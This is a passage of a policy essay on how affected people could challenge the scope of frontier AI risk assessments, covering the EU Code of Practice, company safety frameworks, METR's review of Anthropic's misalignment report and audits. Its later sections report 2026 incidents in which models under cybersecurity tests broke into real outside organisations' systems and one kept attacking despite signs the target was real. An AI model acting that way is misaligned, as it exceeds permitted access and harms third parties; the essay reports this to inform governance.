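*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that a risk can legally be systemic because of a model's reach as well as its new abilities. A popular model can spread the same prejudice through thousands of products. CDT also disputed the chairs' view of the facts, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for frontier models, at least some discrimination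 increases with capability and could qualify as a systemic risk even on the narrow reading.

The chairs have a reasonable case based on the definition's wording, since "specific to" is hard to read as "made more widespread by". But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The Act's lead negotiators wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to object to the narrow reading. The legal materials support making companies investigate whether discrimination qualifies, rather than assuming that it never does.

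The claim that other laws would fill the gap was weaker. CDT went through them in turn:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them, and a system may fall outside the high-risk categories altogether.
- The Act's separate fundamental rights impact assessment covers public authorities and only some private companies.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
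- The Digital Markets Act doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may therefore have to deal with a bias it did not cause and cannot remove. CDT noted that the draft did not even require the model's provider to tell that company what steps the provider had taken to detect bias.

### What the companies asked for

Some developers wanted a shorter compulsory list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, accepted cyberattacks as a risk developers could measure but objected to the other three. It thought there was too little evidence that current models made biological attacks easier or that better models drove misinformation, and it called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that small developers could not show they had assessed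 such risks properly if scientists did not agree on how to assess them. It asked the chairs to move these three to the optional list, at least until the next review.

The complaint about evidence is now weaker for loss of control, because by late 2026 several developers had confirmed that their models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The complaint about resources has held up better. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that overly complex provisions would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. This is a long-standing argument for limiting scope, that assessors who try to cover every risk won't examine any of them well.

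Companies also had better access to the people running the process. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the European Commission and to dedicated workshops. The Commission said in March that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society. At one of these, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, a participant said that requirements on companies needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

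### What moved in the final text

The chairs gave neither side the list it wanted.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
| *Civil society's urgent warning* | Fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images on the list of systemic risks | Left them off the compulsory list but made providers draw on them when looking for other risks |
| CDT | Systemic risk to include harms that come from a model's reach | Counted reach as a contributing factor but kept the link to high-impact capabilities as essential |
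| Hugging Face | Three of the four compulsory risks made optional | Kept all four compulsory |

Torchio and Goodger welcome the final text for no longer distinguishing between tiers of systemic risk. That is only partly right. Appendix 1.4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, still "specifies" the same four risks, and a provider must include them whatever its own analysis finds. For everything else, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process:

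1. The provider lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. Such a risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale.
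4. It analyses the risks it has identified, together with the four compulsory ones, and decides whether they are acceptable.

Suppose employers use a new model to sort job applications, and it marks down people who write in a dialect. The provider has to consider discrimination at the first step. But if it finds that older and weaker models also mark these people down, it can conclude at the third step that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It then has no duty under the Code to test for the problem. The applicants' concern would be listed without anyone having studied it, so the scope of the assessment would not really have widened.

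The change from the third draft still has some value, because a provider that used to be free to ignore discrimination now has to consider it, and the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can question a poor explanation. It is hard to tell who deserves credit for the change. Campaign groups, individual academics and the Act's negotiators all objected within a few weeks of one another, and the groups' texts were not independent. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the joint letter, and Harris signed it too. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs mention only feedback from many sides, difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

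Under the Code's rules drawn up by Samwald and colleagues, a provider listing possible risks must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, a scientific panel and other initiatives that the Office endorses, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. The rules do not require it to consider letters from residents or unions. The provider must also gather general information about each risk, by methods such as web searches, literature reviews and studies of past incidents. It could ask affected people at this stage, but the Code lets it choose its methods.

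Affected people therefore have two indirect routes. They can persuade the AI Office to raise the harm with the provider, much as an English resident can ask a local authority to mention a protected species. The second route opens only after the harm has happened, when it is too late to prevent that incident. Providers must take serious incidents into account, and these include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

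The compulsory list could change at the Code's next review, which Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027. They want the AI Office to add discrimination then. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with input from stakeholders. But they also asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission agreed, discrimination would be harder to add later, even if many people asked for it.

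### Experts, campaign groups and affected people

The word "stakeholders" groups together the 1,000 or so participants, who have very different claims to be heard. An expert knows how a model works or what the law requires. A campaign group works for a cause and usually picks the harms it campaigns on. Affected people bear the harm but may have neither expertise nor an organisation.

Sixteen organisations and individuals signed the joint letter of March 2025, including the children's rights group 5Rights, the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, several policy institutes and a few academics. The European Writers' Council came closest to representing affected people, since developers train models on its members' books, but the letter was about child protection and fundamental rights, not copyright. No group of abuse survivors or rejected job applicants signed in its own name.

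Other critics spoke about affected people rather than as them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the Code to reflect the interests of people "using and subject to AI products". WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, cited its work around the world and the priorities of marginalised groups. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected as a member of three of the working groups. These organisations may be well informed, and they follow the drafts closely enough to notice when a word such as "additional" becomes "optional", which few people with a job and a family would do.

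It also isn't obvious who else could have spoken for the future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, who don't yet know who they are. An expert or a campaign group may be the best representative available for harms like this. The Tsleil-Waututh, by contrast, could be consulted as a community with its own government, and Amsterdam's Participation Council included people who lived on benefits. Discrimination and intimate images also have existing victims, many of whom are easy to find. The chairs could have heard from these victims directly, so their absence from the public record of the argument is harder to excuse.

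The Code distinguishes between experts and lay people in a recital about engaging "expert or lay representatives" of civil society to understand a model's effects. The recital guides how people interpret the commitments, but it doesn't require a provider to invite anyone in particular.

### What companies' own frameworks allow

Outside the EU, and for any risk beyond the Code's four, the main document is the company's own safety framework, a policy explaining which catastrophic risks the company looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's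 34 per cent.

Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, mostly the same ones as in the Code. Most did not explain why they had left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining their exclusions.

OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible, severe, measurable and "net new". A harm that older technology already causes would probably not count as net new, and a harm that nobody has learned to measure would not count as measurable. But neither company explained which criterion each excluded risk had failed. The Canadian company Cohere said it left out models that act or copy themselves without human control because it considered the research too immature. An outsider can at least answer that argument with newer research.

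None of the 12 companies committed to a process for finding new areas of risk before release, and all scored 10 per cent or less on this. A few did better on what happens after release. Meta described workshops and regular exercises to look for new threats, and said it might add new areas to its assessments. But its process for adding them started only when a model could carry out a threat from beginning to end, so a model that gave partial help might not trigger it.

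All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Seven scored 10 per cent or less for having people inside the company whose job is to challenge management's decisions on risk. OpenAI was a partial exception because it had a standing safety group that reviewed evidence and advised its leaders.

Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks, so they could not see whether a company did more or less in private than it promised. They also scored the promises themselves rather than how well companies carried them out. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's relatively good marks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they scored. The findings are therefore a better guide to what an outsider could hold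 these companies to at the time than to what their staff were doing.

The law can enforce a company's framework without widening its scope. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach. A company breaches the law by failing to follow its own framework, so a company that promises to assess fewer harms has fewer commitments that the law can enforce. The EU's Code has a similar weakness. A signatory must describe whether, and how, outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model, apart from formal external evaluations, but it can comply by stating that they have no influence.

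### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer could notice what a company has missed, depending on the reviewer's task. On 20 October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

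METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that are not in the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

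This review is more probing than most of those above. METR published a judgment unflattering to the company and explained that the favourable conclusion might not hold as models improve. The private examples made the review better informed, but readers cannot check them, which was also the problem at Diablo Canyon.

But METR questioned whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, not the scope of the assessment. The review covered a section of Anthropic's report, so its scope followed a boundary that Anthropic had drawn. A reviewer with that task can show that the monitoring is weak, but has no particular reason to ask whether the report should also cover, say, people who lose their savings to a fraud that a model helped run.

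Under the EU's arrangements, too, an independent evaluator can examine a company's list of risks thoroughly without having to question the list itself. In March 2025 CDT complained that external assessors did not have to consider systemic risks that a provider had wrongly left out, only those it had identified. In the final text, model evaluations are still part of analysing "each identified systemic risk".

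### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers like METR also depend on staff to tell them what is missing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

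The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

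Either OpenAI or the researchers could be right, given the public facts. A company has good reasons to control how staff share confidential material, even with a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. But the researchers may be right that OpenAI applied its rules in a way that punished candour. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

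Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. That would affect scope in particular, because METR can test the evidence in a document by reading it, but the quickest way to learn that a company decided not to study something is to hear it from someone who was there. Berger dealt with this problem by ordering Arctic Gas to list every relevant study it held.

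### Auditors appointed by the companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

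The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards. In the meantime, the auditors may have little to check beyond the companies' own policies. Even with the standards in place, an audit of internal controls mostly checks things such as whether the right person approved a release and whether staff ran the required tests. A company could pass even if its assessment omits a serious harm, as long as it followed its own procedure for deciding what to leave out.

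Hiring an auditor does not by itself give affected people a say over the scope of an assessment. They are not the auditor's client and cannot require it to consider their concerns. The standards could change that, for example by requiring auditors to review public complaints about harms the assessment leaves out. Anyone who wants such a rule has until the end of January to persuade the people writing the standards.

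### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are asking the court for a halt to further development of the most advanced models, not for a better assessment. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

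Unlike Finch and the Tsleil-Waututh, the nonprofits have no approval to challenge, and an unfair-practices law doesn't list the effects that a developer must study. The remedy they have asked for would stop development, but if they lose, the companies can keep choosing the same harms to assess.

The suit does put the option of not building the models at all before a judge. The organisers of the 2023 vote with OpenAI removed that option from their list, and the Code's process for identifying risks starts with a model the provider already intends to sell. A court might also order the companies to hand over internal documents, which could reveal harms that staff had raised and managers had left out. A settlement could go further and commit a company to assess particular harms or consult particular groups.

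Those would be side effects, and the nonprofits would control the negotiations. Public Citizen campaigns on behalf of the public, but a translator who has lost her work or a man whose voice a fraudster has copied could take part only if the nonprofits or the judge let them.

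## How a frontier AI safety case could be opened to scope challenges

Frontier developers have not yet had to let affected people contest the scope of a safety case, so there are no results to report. This section instead infers how such a challenge would work from evidence on pipelines, courts, questionnaires and public trials. Some of these inferences are shaky because much of the evidence comes from disputes over particular sites, and a frontier model has no site and few obvious neighbours.

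### What a safety case would have to state

The Tsleil-Waututh could take the tankers to court because the National Energy Board had published a scope that left them out. A developer that claims only that its model is safe to release gives outsiders much less to work with. It would have to state seven things before anyone could challenge the scope properly:

| Item | What the developer would state | What an outsider could then spot |
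|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, with its tools and safeguards | A newer version, or the same model with its safeguards off |
| Uses | Intended uses and foreseeable misuses | A common use that the developer did not list |
| Deployment | Public release, use by the company's own staff, and testing | An activity that begins before release |
| Harms | Each harm that the developer sets out to rule out | A harm that no claim covers |
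| Affected groups | Users, and people who never use the model | A group that bears a harm but does not appear |
| Exclusions | Each use, harm or group that the developer considered and left out | A deliberate omission |
| Reasons | Why the developer left out each one | A reason that is wrong or out of date |

A careful developer should already have much of this on file. Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register, the list of risks a company has identified, should also record the scope and assumptions behind the list and how they changed over time. But they find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The list of affected groups could also be long. For driverless cars, an engineering standard they cite includes pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers as well as passengers.

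The entries on deployment and harms would probably cause the most argument. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that proposals for frontier AI rely mostly on tests of a finished model, and cover the developer's design and training decisions in much less detail. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask who decides that a fault in a model becomes a hazard only above that threshold. They come from the older field of safety engineering and prefer its methods, and some of the work they criticise is at an early stage. But their point about timing applies to any safety case that starts only once the model is finished.

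### Six steps, from publication to reopening

The developer would first publish its scope statement, early enough for objections to change which tests it runs. Canada's Impact Assessment Agency does something similar, so people can comment before it writes its guidelines and then check whether it took up their point. AI developers have no comparable duty, and most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included no explanation for their exclusions.

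A comment period would follow. American agencies invited comments on scope under the 1978 rules, and at the NorthMet mine in Minnesota they reported changing the scope in response to 40 of 132 points. AI developers do not yet have a way to reach everyone affected. A developer could put a notice inside its product, but someone whose voice a fraudster has copied may never have used it. Notices for these people would have to go through banks, consumer groups or victim support services.

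Participants would also need money, mostly for technical help in making their comments specific enough for officials and engineers to use. Berger's inquiry funded Indigenous and environmental groups, and the money helped them answer a company that had spent far more. Nobody runs such a fund for frontier AI. A levy on developers could pay for one, but someone other than the developers would have to choose the recipients.

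The developer would then answer each proposed addition in writing by accepting it, refusing it with a reason, or pointing to the claim that already covers it. Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources answered the NorthMet comments one by one, which is why a student could later count the changes. A written refusal also gives a judge something to review. The EU's Code of Practice does not require providers to answer the public. Each acceptance would have to name the test or study that the developer will add, because adding a word like "discrimination" to a list does not ensure that the risk is assessed.

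An independent body would need the power to order a revision. In the Trans Mountain case, a court ruling brought tankers into the assessment, and the company could not build its pipeline until the Board had studied them. An AI body would need similar leverage, such as the power to hold back a release. METR can publish criticism of a developer but cannot order anything. The EU's AI Office has more authority, but affected people can only try to persuade the office to use it.

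Finally, an incident would reopen the scope. The Brazilian port terminal is a useful precedent because residents widened the assessment after scoping had finished, although the review was slow. Providers under the EU's Code must take serious incidents into account, but an injured person cannot start the process. A better rule would let an outsider reopen the scope by showing that harm occurred outside it or that one of the developer's stated reasons was false.

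### Why the right to sue may matter more than the document

A developer could publish all seven items and still ignore the replies. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that whether an impact assessment works depends more on who can make demands on whom than on what the developer writes down. In their account, a developer reports to a regulator, and the public can take the regulator to court. They expect a regulator that the public cannot sue to drift towards the developer's priorities, because it depends on the developer to define and measure the harm.

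Under American environmental law, for example, opponents of a project usually sue the agency that accepted the assessment, not the company. They need to show that the agency's action adversely affects them, a lower bar than the more direct and material harm they would have to show to sue the company. They can then argue that the assessment ignored an important impact, that it used poor methods, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative.

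Metcalf and colleagues give environmental justice as an example of a subject that entered assessments this way. Developers had long put polluting projects in already damaged places where disadvantaged people lived. Lawsuits and public pressure led to an executive order directing agencies to consider the problem, and they began to study it. Campaigners achieved this despite losing some of their cases, but it depended on an executive order, which a later president can revoke, as President Trump revoked Carter's.

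People harmed by software have done much worse in American courts. Judges there require a concrete injury that is particular to the person suing and either actual or imminent, so a fear of future harm is usually not enough. In one case, Black video creators accused YouTube of restricting their work because of their race. They cited a researcher's complaint about biased filtering tools at Google, which has the same parent company. The judge set this aside because the court could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools, and YouTube had no duty to publish documents that would settle the question.

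American developers can release a model without an agency accepting its safety case. Affected people therefore have no official decision to challenge and have to sue the company, as the nonprofits did in San Francisco in November 2026. Legislators could change this by requiring an agency to approve the scope of each safety case and giving people exposed to an excluded harm the right to contest the approval.

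These cases support most of this argument. Canadian departments publish their AIAs, but a visa applicant still has no easy way to get a missing harm added. But Berger widened his inquiry without a lawsuit, because he had the power to do so and sympathized with the people who asked. Standing also helps much less when judges defer to the agency on scope, as the US Supreme Court told them to in 2025. The document still matters, because Finch and the Tsleil-Waututh needed a written record as well as the right to sue.

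### Tests that reached other people's systems

Suppose a developer's safety case for a chatbot covers the version that customers will use, with all its safeguards on, but not the tests that staff and contractors run before release. The developer might reason that testing makes the product safer and harms nobody.

That reasoning became hard to defend in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular was the contractor for all the tests and described the breaches as a single issue. Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the test machines had live internet access, although the models' instructions described a simulation.

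Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying models could do. A safety case that relied on those safeguards could therefore have described the product accurately and still not helped the organisations that the tests harmed.

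The owners of the affected systems have the clearest grounds to object, followed by any customers whose data the models reached. But Anthropic could initially contact only two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Before the tests, no particular company had reason to think it was at risk. A trade body for firms that run online services, or a security company that knows how test environments fail, could more realistically have objected early.

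Such an objector would need to know several things about the tests:

- who runs them, including contractors and government bodies;
- which safeguards are off;
- whether the test machines can reach the internet, and who checks;
- who is watching, and how quickly they can stop a test;
- whom the developer will tell if something goes wrong, and when.

Outsiders could learn little of this at the time. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it identified the first three incidents and published its account three days after that. But Irregular had told the companies concerned in late July, and according to Constantin their public announcements came over seven weeks, with Google's last. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. If it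 had, those clients' victims could not have found out from Irregular.

A successful challenge would change all five dimensions of the scope:

| Dimension | What the developer would add |
|---|---|
| Activity | Tests before release, whoever runs them |
| Effects | Unauthorised access, exposed data and the cost of repairs |
| Area and period | Any system that the test machines can reach, from the first test onwards |
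| People | The owners of those systems and their customers |
| Alternatives | Tests with no outside connection, or connected tests with live monitoring |

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models. Internet access makes a test more realistic, and Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that benefit against the risk. An affected company would probably weigh the two differently from a developer, which is a good reason to include testing both with and without internet access in the assessment.

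How the objector words the activity would also matter. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the incident involving an Anthropic model, the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If an objector asked the developer to cover only accidental internet connections by contractors, the safety case would still leave out tests like this one.

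The developer would then need a new claim, for instance that no model under test can reach a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. It could support this claim by checking every network connection before a test, monitoring tests live and inspecting its contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that better checks and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

It would also need evidence about the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the test with clearer signs that the target was real, one model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An objector who had asked only for better supervision of contractors would have missed this part of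 the problem.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, and it halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day. Its search of about 141,000 test records missed some that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, and the missed records revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. It also set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The affected organisations did not bring about these changes. Anthropic widened what it examined because of the incidents and its preparations for an outside review. A scope challenge might have had the same effect before anyone was harmed, but only if an outsider had known enough to make one.

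### Starting from the losses that people name

Engineers already use a method that outsiders could join before the developer writes any claims. It is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and it is common in aviation and other dangerous industries. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, describe four stages:

1. Stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent. Analysts draw the system's boundary and identify hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
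2. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including people, software and organisations.
3. They ask how each control action could create a hazard, for example if someone omits it or takes it too late.
4. They work out why that might happen.

Analysts trace every result back to a loss, so they have little reason to look for the causes of a loss that nobody has named. The first stage is therefore the natural place for a scope challenge. Under the handbook, any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable can count, and analysts should document the losses they exclude. But the handbook also allows managers, regulators or customers to define the losses, and its examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators. A bystander would have to argue for a place on that list. Aviation offers a precedent, because an STPA example published by INCOSE, a professional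 body for systems engineers, counts the death or injury of people near an aircraft as well as its passengers.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) shows how easily a risk analysis can omit harm to outsiders. Mylius analysed an AI agent working inside an AI company and listed six losses, all borne by the company, including lost intellectual property, productivity and reputation. He also placed the internet outside the system's boundary and left out work done before deployment. He was only demonstrating the method and noted that a full analysis could include other people's losses. Under his list, though, damage to a stranger's computer would count only if it caused the developer bad publicity, a fine or a legal problem.

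People harmed outside the system boundary can still have their losses counted. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, calls the boundary "an arbitrary construct" in its STPA glossary, and Ulrich similarly argues that no method can prove a boundary right. The *STPA Handbook* recommends including the parts that the designers can control, but says that losses may occur beyond them. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. Similarly, an AI developer can control its own tests and its contracts with testers, even though it cannot control a stranger's computer. The stranger would not have to win an argument about where the system ends, the kind of argument that delayed the Tsleil-Waututh for years.

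In the testing example, an online business might name the loss as someone who never agreed to a test losing control of their systems or data. The hazard is that a model under test can reach those systems. Analysts would turn the hazard into a rule that models must not be able to reach them, and add another that staff must detect any breach, stop the test and tell the owner. They would then ask what happens if nobody disconnects the test machines from the internet, or if someone does so too late. One possible cause, close to what went wrong in 2026, is that the developer and the contractor each believe the connection is already off.

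STPA has a step where outsiders could raise a loss, but it doesn't give them a right to take part. The developer would still choose whom to invite and could rank the outsiders' losses last, so outsiders would also need the written answers and the independent body.

### Objections

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret. A public list of exclusions could show an attacker which dangers nobody has tested for. Details of an incident could also expose its victims, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its test records. But Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to the records and let its employees share confidential information, so an outside reviewer can examine material that the public cannot see. The independent body could allow a developer to withhold an entry from the published statement, provided the body saw the entry and the reason for it. This would leave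 affected people in the position of Mothers for Peace at Diablo Canyon, who got the missing analysis but could not check it. Letting affected people nominate one of the reviewers would help a little.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Canada allows 180 days to plan an assessment, while Anthropic described the conduct of one model in July 2026 and had tested its successor by early September. If every version needed its own comment period, the developer would have to delay releases or people would be commenting on obsolete models. The developer could more practically hold a full consultation once a year on a scope statement covering a whole family of models, and a short one whenever a new version changed an entry. The hazard analysis need not be slow either. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least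 four major incidents. But a dangerous ability might appear between consultations, and the developer would then have to stop and reopen the scope when it least wanted to.

Many of the people at risk from a frontier model are scattered or do not know that they are at risk. Courts have faced this problem before, and Metcalf and colleagues describe how American class actions came to represent "statistical victims", people whom the law treats as a group because they share a risk. Before the tests of 2026, anyone could have described the organisations that the models would enter as firms with systems connected to the internet, even though nobody could have named them. A trade body or a publicly funded advocate could speak for such a group. This works less well when everyone is at risk, as with a pandemic, but developers already assess that risk, so there is less need for a challenge to bring it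 into scope.

Organised groups would probably dominate the process. At NorthMet, interest groups changed the scope much more often than individuals did. A rival company could also use the procedure to delay a competitor. The independent body could require participants to say whom they represent and who pays them, and reserve most of the funding for people directly exposed to a harm. It should also judge each proposal on its merits, not by how many people send it, since organised campaigns can produce thousands of form letters. These rules would reduce the advantage of experienced groups but not remove it. Without any procedure, however, the developer sets the scope alone, and it is better organised than any of these groups.

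The strongest objection to scope challenges is that extra subjects would draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Environmental assessors had the same problem before they adopted scoping, and developers have a limited number of people who can test for dangerous abilities. Mylius himself advises companies that have already identified hazards of particular concern to concentrate on preventing them instead of trying to cover everything. A threshold would help, such as requiring anyone who proposes an addition to name a loss, describe a plausible way for the model to cause it, and show that no existing claim covers it. The developer could still refuse an addition that passed this test if the harm was small, as long as it gave its reasons.

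Some additions to the scope would also improve the work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents, and a developer worried about losing control of a model needs to know whether its tests are sealed. Discrimination in hiring has much less in common with that work. To study it properly, a developer would need to hire different specialists, and the independent body might have to give the developer more time.
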